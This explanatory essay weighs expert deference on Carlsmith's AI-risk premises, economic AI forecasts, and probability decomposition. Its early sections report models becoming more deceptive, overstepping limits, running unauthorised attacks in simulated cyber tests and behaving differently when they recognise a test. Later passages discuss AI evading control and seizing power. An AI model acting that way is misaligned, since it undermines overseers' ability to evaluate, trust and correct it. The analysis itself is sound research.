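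Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the decline. Training a model to persist through obstacles might also make it overstep limits, but no one had established that this caused the decline.

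The builders' report of the problem deserves a lot of weight, especially because their employer lost a product by announcing it. But they detected the problem only after training. They had presumably meant to make a model at least as honest as the last one, and they did not know why they had failed.

Anthropic's incidents are a worse case, because the tests before release did not detect the problem. Here too, staff were better at measuring and repairing a failure than at foreseeing it. They had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Afterwards they searched the training data and found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but they found that it had become less common in newer models and that more alignment training reduced it further.

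Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyberattack scenarios. The model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The Institute cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced this result. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated its worst incident. Two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the model involved in the incident. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

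A model that recognises a test could bias the results in either direction. It might take harmful actions because it has concluded that nothing is real, which would make the test overstate the danger. Or it might behave well because it has concluded that someone is checking, which would make the test understate the danger.

A model can also pass a test because the test doesn't resemble the conditions that bring out the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), experimenters trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added an instruction about code, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code training data, the model again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

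### How much weight to give each answer

A listener can rely heavily on builders' measurements, as long as she remembers what they measured. Suppose an engineer reports that a model never misbehaved in 1,000 tests. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the listener can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3% in situations like the tests.

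Now suppose that 5% of real uses are unlike anything in the tests. The engineer thinks the rate there is 1%, but has no measurements to support this, and it could be 20%. Taking 0.3% for the familiar uses, the overall rate would be:

- if the engineer is right: 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.3%
- if the rate is 20%: 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.3%

The second total is about four times the first, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number nobody has measured.

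Predictions about training that nobody has tried deserve much less weight, and Carlsmith's third premise is mostly a prediction of that kind. Suppose a listener shares his 40% for the premise, and an engineer who is confident that alignment methods will keep improving says 10%. Adopting the 10% would lower Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 1.3% because of an opinion about systems that don't exist yet. If she gave the engineer's number a quarter of the weight and her own three-quarters, she would have 32.5% for the premise and a total of 4.2%. She should be equally cautious about an alarmed engineer's 90%.

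Builders' views could earn more weight than this if their forecasts proved accurate. Before each large training run, a company could ask its engineers to predict the model's score on every safety evaluation, then publish the predictions alongside the results. After a few years, people would know how often the results surprise the engineers.

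## Answering the economic, strategic and philosophical subquestions

Carlsmith's premises also raise questions that nobody can answer by training a model, such as whether companies would pay for APS systems, whether governments would restrain them, and whether a future without human control could still be good. Builders may still know something useful about these questions, and economists, strategists and philosophers may not know the answers.

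### From a better model to a changed economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates AI methods, such as language models, from applications and adoption. In a presentation of the same ideas, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of an application. Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use applications. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in methods may take years to reach the rest of the economy.

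An application can fail even when it does well in testing. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the sepsis first.

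Adoption can take much longer. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

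Builders know most about methods. They also know their own products, though Epic's staff still missed the flaw in theirs. Economists, historians and managers have better evidence about adoption than builders do. A builder who judges adoption from her own office sees staff who understand the tools unusually well and want them to succeed.

One forecast is a small test of whether people who predict a technology well can also predict its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published an essay on what the world would look like in 2026. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, which he conceded in a discussion with one of them. This is one forecaster, chosen as an example by people who disagree with him.

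Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on comparisons with a few earlier technologies and don't attach probabilities to it. They also warn that combining their view with that of people who expect superhuman AI soon may be inconsistent, because the two sides have different theories of how technology changes society. This warning matters to anyone who defers to different experts on different subquestions. But they also say that the effects would be slow even if capabilities advanced rapidly. A person can therefore consistently accept an AI builder's forecast of rapid progress and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of adoption given that progress.

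Slow adoption may protect people less than some suggest. They argue that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But versions of Claude broke into real computer systems during security exercises, and no bank or hospital had to adopt them first.

### Where an economist's model needs a builder

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, the formula is:

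productivity gain = share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

For example, if AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10% and bookkeeping is 2% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.2%.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and assumes that using it will be worth the cost for 23% of those within ten years. The affected share is therefore 0.2 × 0.23 = 4.6%. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, the gain is about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The other rows in this table use invented inputs:

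| | AI could help | Worth the cost | Saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| More capable AI | 60% | 23% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| Larger savings as well | 60% | 23% | 30% | 4.1% |
| Wider use as well | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9.0% |

The first column is mainly for builders to answer, because it depends on what AI systems will be able to do. Economists can better estimate the second, which depends on wages, prices and the cost of reorganising a business. The third requires experiments that compare people working with and without AI. An economist who doubts that AI will matter much may therefore be relying on an outdated view of the technology, while a builder who expects an economic revolution may not have considered the second column.

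Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula but assumes that AI has larger effects on a wider range of occupations. It estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's estimate, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year is at least seven times Acemoglu's.

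The formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important possibility, that AI speeds up research, and argues that even modest changes in how researchers work could double productivity growth. Builders have some evidence of this speedup because they have watched AI accelerate their own research, but it may not apply elsewhere. A drug company still has to wait for clinical trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not allow experiments on people to speed up as easily as experiments on software.

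### Builders' own sense of what AI saves

METR measured the third column for one kind of work in a 2025 experiment. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, collected 246 real tasks from them, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and both groups expected AI to save nearly 40% of the time.

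Programmers soon find out whether their code works, but they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they lack the feedback that would make them good judges of their own speed. This is another reason to discount Anthropic employees' estimates that their latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

METR's trial is old by the standards of AI, and its participants knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help than most people would. When METR repeated it with newer tools, the results pointed towards a speed-up. METR didn't trust the new estimate, because by then many programmers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most. Builders can say which tasks a system can do, but the time it saves still has to be measured, and the economists in METR's trial were no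 better at guessing it.

### Economists and AI specialists compared

If either economists or AI specialists knew much more than the other group about the economic questions, one might expect their forecasts to differ. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on its panel, two groups at a time. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

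But groups can agree and all be wrong, and with only about 70 people in some groups, the comparison could miss modest differences. It also provides little evidence about the people building AI, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Karger and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate views about AI from views about the economy. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario and then forecast economic growth, both overall and assuming a given scenario came true.

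The groups had similar views on progress. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and AI experts gave 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. All the groups also expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year in the late 2020s. They differed more about the late 2040s, especially in the rapid scenario:

| Median forecast of annual growth, 2045–2049 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
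|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing 5.3% doubles in about 13. The economists who expected modest growth most often said that new technologies take decades to raise productivity. The respondents who predicted the most growth tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. Neither view has been fairly tested on technology this capable.

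Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. This matters for partial deference, as a rough calculation shows. The economists forecast growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance. If we treat their medians as averages, growth outside that scenario must be about 2.3%, because 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.3% = 2.5%. If a builder persuades a listener who holds these forecasts that rapid progress has a 50% chance, her growth forecast rises only to 0.5 × 3.5% + 0.5 × 2.3% = 2.9%. If she also adopts the AI experts' 5.3% for the rapid scenario, it rises to 3.8%. Most of the increase comes from changing her estimate of growth under rapid progress, and builders have less evidence on that question.

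The sample limits what the comparison can show. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121, of whom 69 were economists, 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy. They combined the last two groups as "AI experts", so the 5.3% isn't purely a forecast by people who build AI. The forecasts for 2030 should give an early indication of which group is right, though the forecasts for the 2040s can't be checked for a long time.

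### Whether companies and governments would slow down

Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises depend partly on how people respond to danger. Builders know things about their own companies that outside strategists don't. They may know what executives say in private, who can stop a release and whether anyone has used that power.

The public sees only the eventual decisions, while an insider could probably tell how competition affects them. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a product because of safety tests, but not whether it would do so if a rival were about to overtake it. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down may mean that he was reluctant for Anthropic to slow down alone.

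Even a well-informed insider's knowledge of her own company isn't enough to predict what it will do, because each company's choice depends on the others. Suppose an engineer says that, if tests revealed a serious danger, her company would pause with 90% probability if its main rival also paused and 20% if the rival carried on. If the rival has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that her company pauses is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. If the rival has only a 20% chance, it is 34%. She may have excellent evidence for the 90% and the 20% but none for the rival's chance of pausing.

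Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. They think these races happened because companies could leave others to pay for accidents, and ended when regulation made the companies pay. They also argue that safety can help a company win, and compare four self-driving car companies. Waymo, the most cautious, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

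Four companies are too few to show that caution caused the success. The older industries are limited as evidence for a different reason, because their accidents killed people but left governments able to learn and pass laws, whereas the failure in Carlsmith's fifth premise might remove that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could be so big and powerful that its failure brings down civilisation, and they regard such concentration of power as the more serious problem.

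Builders have much less evidence about governments. An engineer might know that an official visited her office, but not how that official's government would react if a rival country refused to stop. Soldiers, diplomats and intelligence analysts know more, though much of what they know is secret, and Tetlock's results are a reason to doubt anyone's long-term political forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper study, so their reassuring account of races doesn't cover military competition, which may matter most.

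### Whether people could stop a harmful system

Several professions have useful knowledge about stopping machines. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading may have helped send share prices plunging, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Computer security specialists give each program only the access it needs. Engineers design equipment to return to a safe state when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can apply these methods to AI without anyone solving alignment first.

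The case for controlling AI with ordinary software safeguards relies on a forecast that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. A security specialist can judge whether a safeguard would stop an ordinary program, but to judge the forecast she needs to know what AI systems will be able to do, and the people who build them disagree about that.

The listener also needs to check which premise the specialist is addressing. Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already evaded control and caused more than $1 trillion of damage. If a specialist says that monitoring and restricted access would catch 95% of dangerous systems, she is mostly addressing the fourth premise. For the fifth, the listener has to ask how likely people are to recover in the other 5% of cases, when the usual safeguards have failed and everyone knows it.

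The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that they gave the fifth premise 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. He didn't move far towards their estimate, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because their record on long-range questions is less proven. But he suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight each consideration deserves, and says good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, which gives them a somewhat better claim than engineers to judge how governments would respond to a crisis, though that claim is still weak for forecasts about 2070.

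### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

The sixth premise is that if nearly all of humanity permanently lost power, this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers it largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and he says this makes him "additionally disinclined to defer" to the superforecasters, who gave it a probability of 40% where he gave 95%.

Part of the premise is a forecast of what AI systems would do with the world, and part is a judgment about which futures are worth having. The table gives three possible futures after humanity loses control, with invented probabilities:

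| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing of value replaces them | 60% |
| Humans live comfortably but never again control their future | 25% |
| AI systems replace humans and have rich lives of their own | 15% |

Someone who thinks only the first future destroys humanity's potential would give the sixth premise 60%. If she thinks humans need to govern themselves to fulfil that potential, she would add the second future's probability and give 85%. If she thinks only a human future could fulfil it, she would give 100%. All three answers use the same forecast, so better forecasting couldn't show which one is right.

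Builders have slightly more evidence than other people about the probabilities in the table, because they study what trained systems pursue. Their work gives them no advantage in judging whether the second or third future would be a catastrophe.

Philosophers do poorly on most of the four questions about expertise, even though they are the obvious people to ask instead. Nobody has ever shown a philosopher to be wrong about which futures are worth having, so philosophers get no feedback and have no track record. They have no private evidence either. They also disagree about what makes a life good and whether a machine could have one, so a listener who wanted to defer would first have to choose a philosopher, probably one whose values she already shared.

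Philosophers have practice in noticing when two beliefs conflict. A philosopher might ask a listener whether it would be a catastrophe if humans slowly evolved into a very different species, and if not, why replacement by AI systems is worse. The question could change her mind without her deferring to the philosopher, because she can examine the argument herself. But she can't check an engineer's claim about an unreleased model, so she has to trust the engineer or ignore the claim.

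The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith, who is himself a philosopher. His readers need not adopt his number on a question of value, just as he need not adopt the superforecasters'.

### When nobody has the expertise

On the fifth premise and parts of the others, no group has both relevant evidence and a record of using it well. The listener still needs a number, or at least a range. Several estimates are better than one if people reached them independently. Carlsmith's 40% and the superforecasters' 5% are only partly independent, because the superforecasters were reviewing his report. Estimates from ten engineers who work in the same office and read the same blogs may be little more useful than an estimate from one of them.

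She should also keep the range wide. With Carlsmith's other answers unchanged, 5% for the fifth premise gives a total of 0.6%, and 40% gives 5.1%. The average of the two estimates, 22.5%, gives 2.9%, which she can use if a decision requires a single figure. But if she reports only the 2.9%, readers won't know that the total could easily be several times lower or nearly twice as high. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study also gave wide ranges for the rapid scenario, typically from 1% to 7% for annual growth in the late 2040s.

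Base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, can keep an estimate from depending entirely on a vivid story, but they depend on which cases count as similar. If the listener wants to know whether governments would agree to restrict dangerous AI, she might look at the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which nearly every country agreed to phase out. She might also look at nuclear weapons, which several countries went on building after others had promised not to. AI resembles the chemicals in that private companies make it, and nuclear weapons in that armies want it. She could reasonably use both cases and widen the range of her estimate to reflect their different outcomes.

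She should label any remaining estimates as her own judgment. Suppose she takes from builders an 80% chance that APS systems become technically possible, takes from economists an 80% chance that anyone could afford them, and guesses a 15% chance that humanity would fail to contain a disaster. If she labels the 15% as her guess, a reader who knows more about wars or emergencies can replace it and keep the rest. Without the label, that reader might assume it came from an expert and defer to it.

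## Multiplying the answers into one probability

A listener who has a probability for every subquestion can multiply them, as Carlsmith did to reach 5.1%. The product can differ greatly from the probability that the people who answered the subquestions give for the whole claim. If it does, the listener has to work out why before relying on either number.

### What the superforecasters answered

Good Judgment's study of Carlsmith's premises began in September 2022, when 21 superforecasters reviewed his report separately. They then discussed it with other superforecasters on a shared platform. In May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the work.

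The table compares the medians from *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* with Carlsmith's answers. The last column shows what his 5.1% total would become if he adopted the median for that premise and kept his other five answers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | His total with their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
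| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Some seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | |

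The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. But when Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six are true, the median answer was 1%. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and a 6% chance that, if it did, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it. These multiply to 2.4%, about 12 times the 0.2% figure.

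One reason for the mismatch is that medians don't multiply. Suppose three forecasters each judge two steps:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 36% |

Two of the three forecasters think the outcome has a 36% chance, but the medians for the steps multiply to only 16%, even though nobody has made a mistake. The gap can also go the other way. If the forecasters had answered 60% and 10%, 10% and 60%, and 60% and 60%, the median total would be 6%, while the medians for the steps would multiply to 36%.

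In the first round of Good Judgment's study, when the forecasters worked alone, their median answers for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median total probability of 0.3%. By May 2023 the product was only a fifth of the median total. Someone who has each person's full set of answers should multiply the answers in each set and then take the median of the totals. This isn't possible when each answer comes from a different person.

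Medians don't fully explain the mismatch, because some forecasters' own answers didn't multiply to the total they gave. One gave six answers that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%, and another gave answers that multiply to 0.007% but a total of 5%. Good Judgment had warned the forecasters in its survey that a chain of premises might bias them towards low numbers, and had asked whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

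The questions about AGI produced a higher figure partly because they allow 130 more years for the catastrophe and don't require strong incentives or $1 trillion of damage along the way. They also assume AGI instead of APS systems. Carlsmith notes that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems can both be right, because the definitions differ, but he is unsure whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. Replacing the 80% in his chain with the 40% would halve the superforecasters' product without any new evidence about the risk.

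Changing the question also narrowed a disagreement in another study, where the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI risk and sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. When asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%.

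### Whether technical agreement would close the gap

Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the superforecasters', although they are more pessimistic than he is about half of the premises. Their first three answers multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. His product is higher because of the last three answers, which multiply to 24.7% for him and 0.5% for them, a ratio of about 49.

The first and third premises depend most on technical knowledge. Suppose builders proved that APS systems will be feasible and that safe ones will be much harder to build, so that everyone gave both premises 100%. The totals would be:

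- Carlsmith: 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 20%
- Superforecasters: 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.45%

Both totals would rise, but Carlsmith's would be 44 times theirs instead of 25. Builders also have some evidence on the fourth premise. If everyone gave that premise 100% as well, the totals would be 30% and 1.8%, still a 17-fold gap.

Most of the remaining gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from the fifth premise, where his answer is eight times theirs. The sixth premise also matters, and it is largely about values. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' first five answers but agrees with Carlsmith that permanent loss of power would almost certainly be a catastrophe gets an overall probability of 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

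The Forecasting Research Institute's study also suggests that settling near-term questions does little to reduce disagreement. The researchers looked for cruxes that would soon be resolved, and expected one of the best to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the worried group and the sceptics by only about 1 point.

These calculations leave the later answers unchanged when the earlier ones rise to 100%, which is correct in principle. People answering the question about the fifth premise are already told to assume that safe systems are much harder to build, so learning that this is true should not change their answer. But that holds only if they really made the assumption, which many people find difficult.

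### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He argued that the party would go to great lengths to stop a candidate it saw as unreliable and hard to elect. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints his explanation that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%.

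By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that he would get through the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as his main example of how people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 fighting for delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won the early contests.

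Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates, so that stage was optional.

Like Soares, Yudkowsky thinks that people avoid extreme probabilities, and he adds that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially likely to do so. To match the markets in March, someone would have needed to give Trump something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Without the markets, those numbers would have sounded rash. If each of six steps really has a 95% chance, all six will happen 74% of the time, but a cautious person who gives each step 80% will get 26%.

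Silver decided that 2% was too low, though Trump's win alone doesn't prove it, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), an online discussion of his later article on the mistake, quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. With six equal stages, a total in that range requires about 70% at each stage instead of 50%, so a modest error at each stage was enough to make the total far too low.

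A stronger sign of error is that the same method gives absurd results for the other candidates. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that each of the 17 original candidates had to gain attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If each had a 2% chance of the nomination, their chances would add up to only 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win it. Silver could reply that the party's hostility made Trump's path harder, but Trump was also leading the polls, so it is hard to believe that everyone else had much better odds at every stage.

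### What the chain rule requires

The chain rule is a theorem, so if each answer is right and assumes the earlier steps, the product is right too. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not reason in this way at all, but the mistakes are in the answers, not in multiplying them.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method after Yudkowsky used one of his estimates as a bad example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on everything before it going well. For example, he thought reviving him by computer simulation was unlikely to be too expensive, because a society able to do it at all would probably have very cheap computers. He agrees that it is hard to imagine a series of surprises and everything they would imply, and he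 considers this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman's best evidence comes from business. Companies often estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who continue at each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. A reader who disagreed with niplav's *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* said it seems natural to work out a football team's chance of winning the World Cup from its chance in each match. People can measure each of these steps from thousands of past visitors or matches, but nobody can measure Carlsmith's fifth premise that way.

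The following example shows how much conditioning matters when the steps share a cause. Suppose there are two possible worlds, equally likely. In the hard world, AI systems are hard to control, and each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. In the easy world, each step has a 30% chance. The true probability of all four steps is:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 33%

The average chance of any single step is 60%. Someone who answers 60% four times and multiplies gets 13%, less than half the right answer. She has forgotten that each step makes the hard world more likely. If she updates as she goes, her answers rise:

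| Step | Chance that the world is hard, before this step | Chance of the step | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |

The difficulty of controlling capable AI systems plays a similar role in Carlsmith's chain because it affects the third, fourth and fifth premises. The superforecasters' medians imply only a 10% chance that the first four premises all come true. A superforecaster judging the fifth premise therefore has to imagine a world she considers unlikely.

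Suppose a superforecaster gives the hard world only a 10% chance, and thinks people would permanently lose power in half of hard worlds but only 2% of easy ones. Her overall chance of people losing power is then 6.8%. Suppose she also thinks AI systems would cause $1 trillion of damage in 60% of hard worlds and 5% of easy ones. After such a disaster, the hard world would have a 57% chance, and the chance of losing power would be about 29%. She should give that answer when asked about the risk after such a disaster, but she might answer 7% if she pictured today's world.

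The correction can also go the other way. A $1 trillion disaster would frighten governments, which might then shut down dangerous systems they would otherwise tolerate. Someone who expects this could reasonably give the fifth premise a lower probability after the disaster than before it. The median of 5% doesn't show whether the superforecasters considered such a response or failed to imagine the disaster properly, but many of their written reviews are public, so a reader can check.

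Reluctance to give extreme answers explains little of their low total, since 5% is already far from 50%. Some readers also objected to Yudkowsky's use of the word "fallacy", because it lets people dismiss any multi-step estimate without finding an error in it. One of them quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting contest that the superforecasters came from, who said its top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time".

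### How listing routes raises a total

Splitting an outcome into alternative routes tends to have the opposite effect. In experiments that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, one group of students estimated, on average, that 58% of American deaths come from natural causes. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Naming a cause brings to mind examples that the general description doesn't.

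People also give too little weight to causes that a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. People who saw the full diagram put 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that category should have risen to 47% to cover the missing causes, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as students.

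Kaufman's first cryonics estimate had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons. After discussing his list of possible failures with other people, he became more confident that it was nearly complete and cut that figure by more than half.

A listener who thinks about AI catastrophe as a list of routes is exposed to the same bias. Suppose she writes down ten routes and gives each 2%, because 2% feels like the smallest number worth writing. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If she had written 0.2% for each, the total would be about 2%. The bias also affects lists of ways humanity could survive, such as the plateau, ban, alignment and oversight stories, where a longer list tends to make people too optimistic.

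Any length of list introduces some bias, because a short list tends to hide routes and a long one can exaggerate them. Before showing anyone her list, a listener can at least ask for one direct probability that AI causes a catastrophe by any route, to see how much the list changes the answer.

### Experiments on splitting

Most experiments on decomposition ask people to estimate quantities instead of probabilities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided 151 students at random into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other answered smaller questions, such as how many people smoked and how many cigarettes they smoked a day, from which the researchers calculated the total. Splitting the question gave significantly better estimates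 in nine of 13 comparisons and worse ones in one. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

Later evidence is less encouraging. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested 280 people on ten quantities and found that splitting helped only when the quantity was both very large and unfamiliar. The table shows six of the ten quantities. An error of 2 means a typical answer was twice or half the true value.

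| Quantity in the United States | Error when asked directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities of a million or more, and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. The median error on the six large quantities fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8, roughly a threefold improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong describe this gain as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one error from the other.

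Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants failed because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole and the errors were not independent. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. This is a danger with AI risk, because someone who is too worried in general is likely to give several premises too high a probability.

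It is unclear how far these results apply to Carlsmith's chain. His question might meet both conditions, since the chance of an AI catastrophe is uncertain and a very small probability is an extreme quantity. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities, such as the chance of dying of botulism, as another kind of extreme value, but they didn't test any. Much of the gain in their experiments probably came from helping people who have no feel for billions, and someone who thinks the answer is between 1% and 30% doesn't have that problem.

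*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review by the researcher known as niplav, found that most of the successful experiments concerned either quantities or time series. In the time-series experiments, forecasters estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern of sales, for example, and then combined them. Neither kind of task is much like multiplying the probabilities of several events. The review also quotes earlier researchers' warning that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the smaller questions are less familiar than the original or if answering so many tires people out.

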